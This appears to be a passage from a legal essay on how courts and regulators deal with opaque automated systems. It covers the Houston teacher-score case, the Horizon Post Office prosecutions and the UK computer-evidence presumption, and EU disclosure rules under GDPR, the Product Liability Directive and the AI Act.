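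Banking law reduces the advantage a firm gains when its system cannot be inspected. Dutch supervisors can demand a firm's business records, and a firm that refuses to cooperate commits a separate breach. The EU's anti-money-laundering directive also requires banks to be able to show their supervisor that their customer checks are appropriate to the risks. A bank that cannot explain how its monitor works may therefore break the law even if the monitor catches most launderers. But the supervisor would have proved only that the bank could not explain its system, and the bank could correct that by documenting the system without changing it.

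Article 8 would not help a bank customer directly, because the Convention binds states and bunq is a private company. The customer would have to rely on data protection law or on a statute that protects customers.

### Houston's teacher scores

American constitutional law puts a similar burden on public employers. The Houston school district rated its teachers with EVAAS, a statistical program designed and sold by the software company SAS. EVAAS used standardised test data to estimate how much a teacher's pupils had improved compared with other pupils in the state. The district used low EVAAS scores as a reason to end teachers' contracts.

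In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a teachers' union challenged the district's use of a SAS program to score teachers. SAS treated the program's equations and code as trade secrets, and the district did not check the scores itself. The union's expert received limited access but could not reproduce them. Federal magistrate judge Stephen Smith noted that anything from a data-entry mistake to a fault in the code could make a score wrong. The district would not promptly correct even an acknowledged mistake, because recalculating one teacher's score could change the scores of others.

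Under the US Constitution, a public body must follow a fair procedure before it takes away a job in which the employee has a protected interest. Smith let the teachers' claim go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct, and they did not have to show that any score was wrong. He dismissed their separate claim that judging teachers by these scores was irrational, since a public employer may lawfully use a blunt measure. The teachers therefore had a stronger case against the secrecy of the scoring than against its quality.

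Smith did not order SAS to reveal its program. He reasoned that if secret algorithms are incompatible with a fair procedure, the proper remedy is to overturn the employer's policy and leave the trade secrets alone. Under that remedy, the supplier keeps its secret, but its customer may not use the product for decisions that people are entitled to contest. In October 2017 the district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not independently verify.

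The ruling has limited authority because the case never reached trial. Most employees of private firms also cannot use the argument, since the constitutional guarantee applies only to government.

### Horizon and the working computer

Secrecy helped the accuser in the prosecutions of British subpostmasters, who ran local post offices. Their branches used Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office. Horizon used no machine learning, only rules that programmers had written. If the cash in a branch fell short of Horizon's figure, the Post Office expected the subpostmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many subpostmasters. Law Gazette reports that courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting between 1999 and 2015.

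Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its output. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, asked prosecuting organisations whether to drop this requirement, according to Computer Weekly. The Post Office replied that prosecutions of subpostmasters might fail merely because the evidence did not meet technical requirements. The commission recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament followed its advice.

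A common-law presumption replaced section 69. A government consultation, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), describes it as a presumption that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Prosecutors must still prove theft beyond reasonable doubt, but they need not prove that the software worked until the defence produces some evidence that it did not. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that in practice this reverses the burden of proof. The evidence of a fault usually lies inside a system that the accuser or its supplier controls, and even an expert may struggle to explain a learned system's output.

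The presumption is also a poor guide to the cases that reach court. Suppose 10,000 branches use accounting software that falsely reports a shortfall in one branch a month. A court that presumed the software was working would be right about 99.99% of monthly accounts, but over 15 years the software would produce 180 false shortfalls. If theft caused another 300, more than a third of the people facing a shortfall would be innocent. Prosecutors pick the branches where the figures do not add up, and a fault is most likely in those branches.

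It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, on the Post Office Scandal website, states that its author knows of no case against a subpostmaster in which the presumption was quoted. The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, argues that the repeal made computer evidence easier to admit but did not change what the Post Office had to prove. In *Hamilton v Post Office* (2021), the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions because the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's problems properly and to disclose what it should have about them. The presumption probably made such failures easier by giving the Post Office less reason to look for faults, but it did not excuse them.

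The faults came to light in a civil case that more than 550 subpostmasters brought against the Post Office. Their barristers began looking for evidence in 2015, according to Computer Weekly, and in 2019 the High Court found that bugs in Horizon had caused false shortfalls. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, most of which went to the claimants' legal and funding costs. In a Lords debate in 2026, Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, said the Post Office had spent over £100 million on litigation over the scandal. A defendant accused of taking a few thousand pounds could not have paid for an investigation on that scale.

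### British reform in 2026

The government's consultation closed on 15 April 2025. In February 2026, members of the House of Lords tried to bring back section 69 through an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill. Baroness Chakrabarti, who proposed the amendment, said the old rule required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had misused the computer and that it had either worked properly or had faults that did not affect the output (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

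The old rule might not have saved many subpostmasters, because courts had not applied it strictly. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords allowed a store detective who knew how the shop's tills worked to vouch for them. The Post Office could have called someone from Fujitsu to do the same, and it did call a Fujitsu engineer at the 2010 trial of Seema Misra, whose conviction the Court of Appeal quashed in 2021.

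Section 69 would be weaker still against a learned system, because a monitor that misses two thirds of money launderers may be operating exactly as built. To test it, a court would have to ask about its error rates on comparable cases, not whether the computer had broken down. For the same reason, a bank could not use the presumption to show that its monitor was adequate. At most, the court would presume that the software had produced the scores it was built to produce.

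Ministers of both main parties have defended the presumption by arguing that almost every criminal case involves some computer evidence and that a change would cause delay, according to a speech by Baroness Kidron reproduced by Parallel Parliament. Prosecutors use phone records, card payments and camera footage every day, and few defendants dispute that the computer recorded them correctly.

Chakrabarti's redrafted amendment of 10 March 2026 met much of this objection. It would have abolished the presumption but kept computer evidence admissible if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. Prosecutors would have had to prove reliability only when the defence had a reasonable challenge. According to Parallel Parliament, the minister, Baroness Levitt, had written to Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for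 the subpostmasters, about the law abroad. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols. Arbuthnot pointed out that criminal justice had not ground to a halt in those countries.

Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after Levitt indicated that she would deal with the problem through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts run their cases. The bill became law in May without changing the presumption. Rules of procedure could require prosecutors to disclose known faults or give notice that they rely on a computer's output, but they probably could not abolish a common-law presumption. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules, agreed on 12 June that it could not determine when expert evidence is admissible because that was a matter for the common law (*Minutes*, 2026).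 The minutes list no discussion of computer evidence.

Kidron asked in March how someone accused because of a software error could make their case without proper access to the system. Neither the old section 69 nor a simple repeal of the presumption would provide that access. The question also matters for people convicted because of Capture, the floppy-disk software the Post Office used before Horizon. The first such case was heading to the Court of Appeal in March 2026, and the Post Office was opposing it, according to Parallel Parliament.

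Civil courts have somewhat different rules. Parliament removed the civil equivalent of section 69 in 1995 without putting any presumption in its place (Mayer Brown, 2025). Still, Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster whom the Post Office sued over a shortfall of about £26,000, lost in 2007. He had no lawyer at the trial and had to pay £321,000 in costs.

### Who can force disclosure under EU law

EU law gives different people different ways into a closed system.

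| Provision | Who can use it | Purpose | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), right of access | The person about whom a system made a decision | To understand and contest a fully automated decision with serious effects | Since May 2018 |
| Product Liability Directive, Articles 9 and 10 | People whom a defective product has harmed | To claim compensation for injury, damaged property or lost personal data | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
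| AI Act, Articles 74 and 77 | Market surveillance authorities, and public bodies that protect fundamental rights | To check high-risk AI systems | Most high-risk duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | The European Commission | To check general-purpose AI models | Since 2 August 2026 |

The EU Court of Justice explained the right of access in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

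Suppose an applicant scores 48 and needs 50. If the company explains that three years at the same address instead of one would have raised the score to 52, an applicant who has lived there for four years can prove that the record is wrong. But the explanation would not show how often the system misjudges other people, so it would be weak evidence that the scoring method was inadequate.

The right also covers few of the decisions a bank makes while monitoring payments. It applies to fully automated decisions, although the court held in 2023 that a credit score can count as one if a lender draws strongly on it. If an analyst reviews each alert and decides what to do, the customer may not be able to use the right. Banks are also not allowed to tell customers that they have reported them to the authorities.

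### Presumed defects

The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. It goes further than disclosure, because a court may have to presume that a product was defective. EU countries must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026.

Suppose software in an insulin pump gives a patient too large a dose. Under Article 9, a patient who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the pump's logs and test results. The court must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer does not comply, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the pump was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the patient proves that the pump broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or that an obvious malfunction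 caused the harm in ordinary use.

The manufacturer might instead hand over everything, including a model with millions of parameters that no expert can interpret. Under Article 10, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the pump was likely defective, or that a defect likely caused the harm. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

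How much the easier standard helps depends on the country. Where a civil claimant must normally show only that something is more likely than not, a standard of "likely" may be no lower than the usual one. In Germany, where the judge must normally be convinced of a fact, the easier standard could make a large difference.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover a refused loan, a purely financial loss or discrimination, and companies cannot claim under it. A regulator such as DNB cannot use it to show that a bank's monitoring was inadequate. In February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw its proposal for a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have created disclosure duties and presumptions for fault-based claims.

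Discrimination claims have their own rule, which the EU Court of Justice set out in *Danfoss* (1989). A Danish employer awarded individual pay supplements by criteria that employees could not see, and men earned nearly 7% more than women on average. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. People set the pay in that case, but the reasoning applies equally to software.

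In *Danfoss*, secrecy counted as evidence against a private firm only if the claimant also proved a statistical difference. A rejected loan applicant who knows only that the lender's model is secret therefore cannot rely on the ruling, but would have a far better case with proof that the model refuses women much more often than men.

### Regulators' access under the AI Act

The AI Act gives authorities access to AI systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, decide on public benefits or evaluate employees. A European version of Houston's teacher scores would probably be high-risk. Under Article 74, a market surveillance authority can obtain the provider's documentation and the training, validation and testing data, if necessary through a remote connection. For most high-risk systems that banks use in their financial services, the financial supervisor acts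 as the market surveillance authority.

An authority can demand the source code only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation have proved insufficient. This order suits learned systems because their code alone reveals little. Under Article 77, public bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation that the Act requires. If the documentation is not enough to establish whether somebody has broken the law, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test of the system.

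The EU AI Act originally set most high-risk duties to start on 2 August 2026. In May 2026 legislators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until those dates, authorities will have few high-risk requirements to check a system against. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models, which include requesting documents and running its own evaluations, began as planned on 2 August 2026.

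These powers would not have helped DNB against bunq. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include monitoring for money laundering, and its entry on creditworthiness excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. DNB would still have to use its ordinary supervisory powers. Private claimants cannot use Articles 74 or 77, but a regulator's finding that a product broke a mandatory safety requirement could help an injured person establish a presumption that the product was defective.

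### Trade secrets

Trade secrets have become a weaker reason for refusing all access. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the EU Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule. The Product Liability Directive also requires courts to protect confidential information during a case. In New Jersey, the appeal court let a defence expert read DNA software under a protective order.

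Companies have a legitimate interest in not publishing how their systems work. A competitor could copy a credit model, and a money launderer who knew a monitoring system's thresholds could stay below them. The Dutch state's fear that people would adapt to SyRI was also reasonable. These concerns are about publication, and they are not reasons to withhold everything from a judge, a regulator or an expert bound by confidentiality.

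Under confidential review, the person affected may lose because of evidence that only others have seen. This is less serious in a dispute over a phone contract than in a murder trial. The more a person stands to lose, the stronger the case for Smith's solution in Houston, which is to let the supplier keep its secret and forbid the decision.

### Secrecy and punishment

Presumptions against a secretive party fit compensation claims best. If a court wrongly presumes that an insulin pump was defective, the manufacturer or its insurer bears a loss that the patient would otherwise have borne, but if it wrongly presumes a breach in order to impose a fine, it punishes an innocent firm. EU law against racial discrimination reflects this difference. Its rule shifting the burden of proof to the defendant does not apply in criminal proceedings.

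The presumption of innocence allows some shifts in the burden of proof. In *Salabiaku v France* (1988), a man went to the airport to pick up a parcel and took a locked trunk that contained cannabis. French customs law presumed that anyone in possession of smuggled goods was responsible for them. The European Court of Human Rights held that states must keep such presumptions within reasonable limits that take account of what is at stake and preserve the rights of the defence. It found no violation because the French courts had weighed the evidence rather than applying the presumption automatically.

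In *Murray v United Kingdom* (1996), the same court accepted that judges may draw conclusions from a defendant's silence when the evidence clearly calls for an explanation, but may not convict solely or mainly because of it. The same approach would suit a bank that will not explain its monitor. Suppose a supervisor finds that the monitor gave a score of 3 to a student who received €400,000 from abroad in a month. These facts call for an explanation, and the bank's failure to give one would strengthen the case for a fine. If the supervisor knows only that the bank's model is opaque, the bank's silence proves very little.

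The protection against self-incrimination also affects what the supervisor can use. In *Saunders v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that the protection does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as documents seized under a warrant. A model's parameters, logs and past scores already exist, so a bank would struggle to withhold them on this ground. An explanation the bank has to write for the supervisor is closer to testimony, and it may be what the supervisor most needs when the system is a learned one.

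Companies have less protection against self-incrimination than individuals. EU competition law, for example, obliges them to hand over documents and answer factual questions, but not to admit an infringement. A supervisor preparing a fine would therefore do better to ask bunq what score each customer received on which date than to ask why its monitoring was inadequate. An expert can then work out from the model why the scores were so low.
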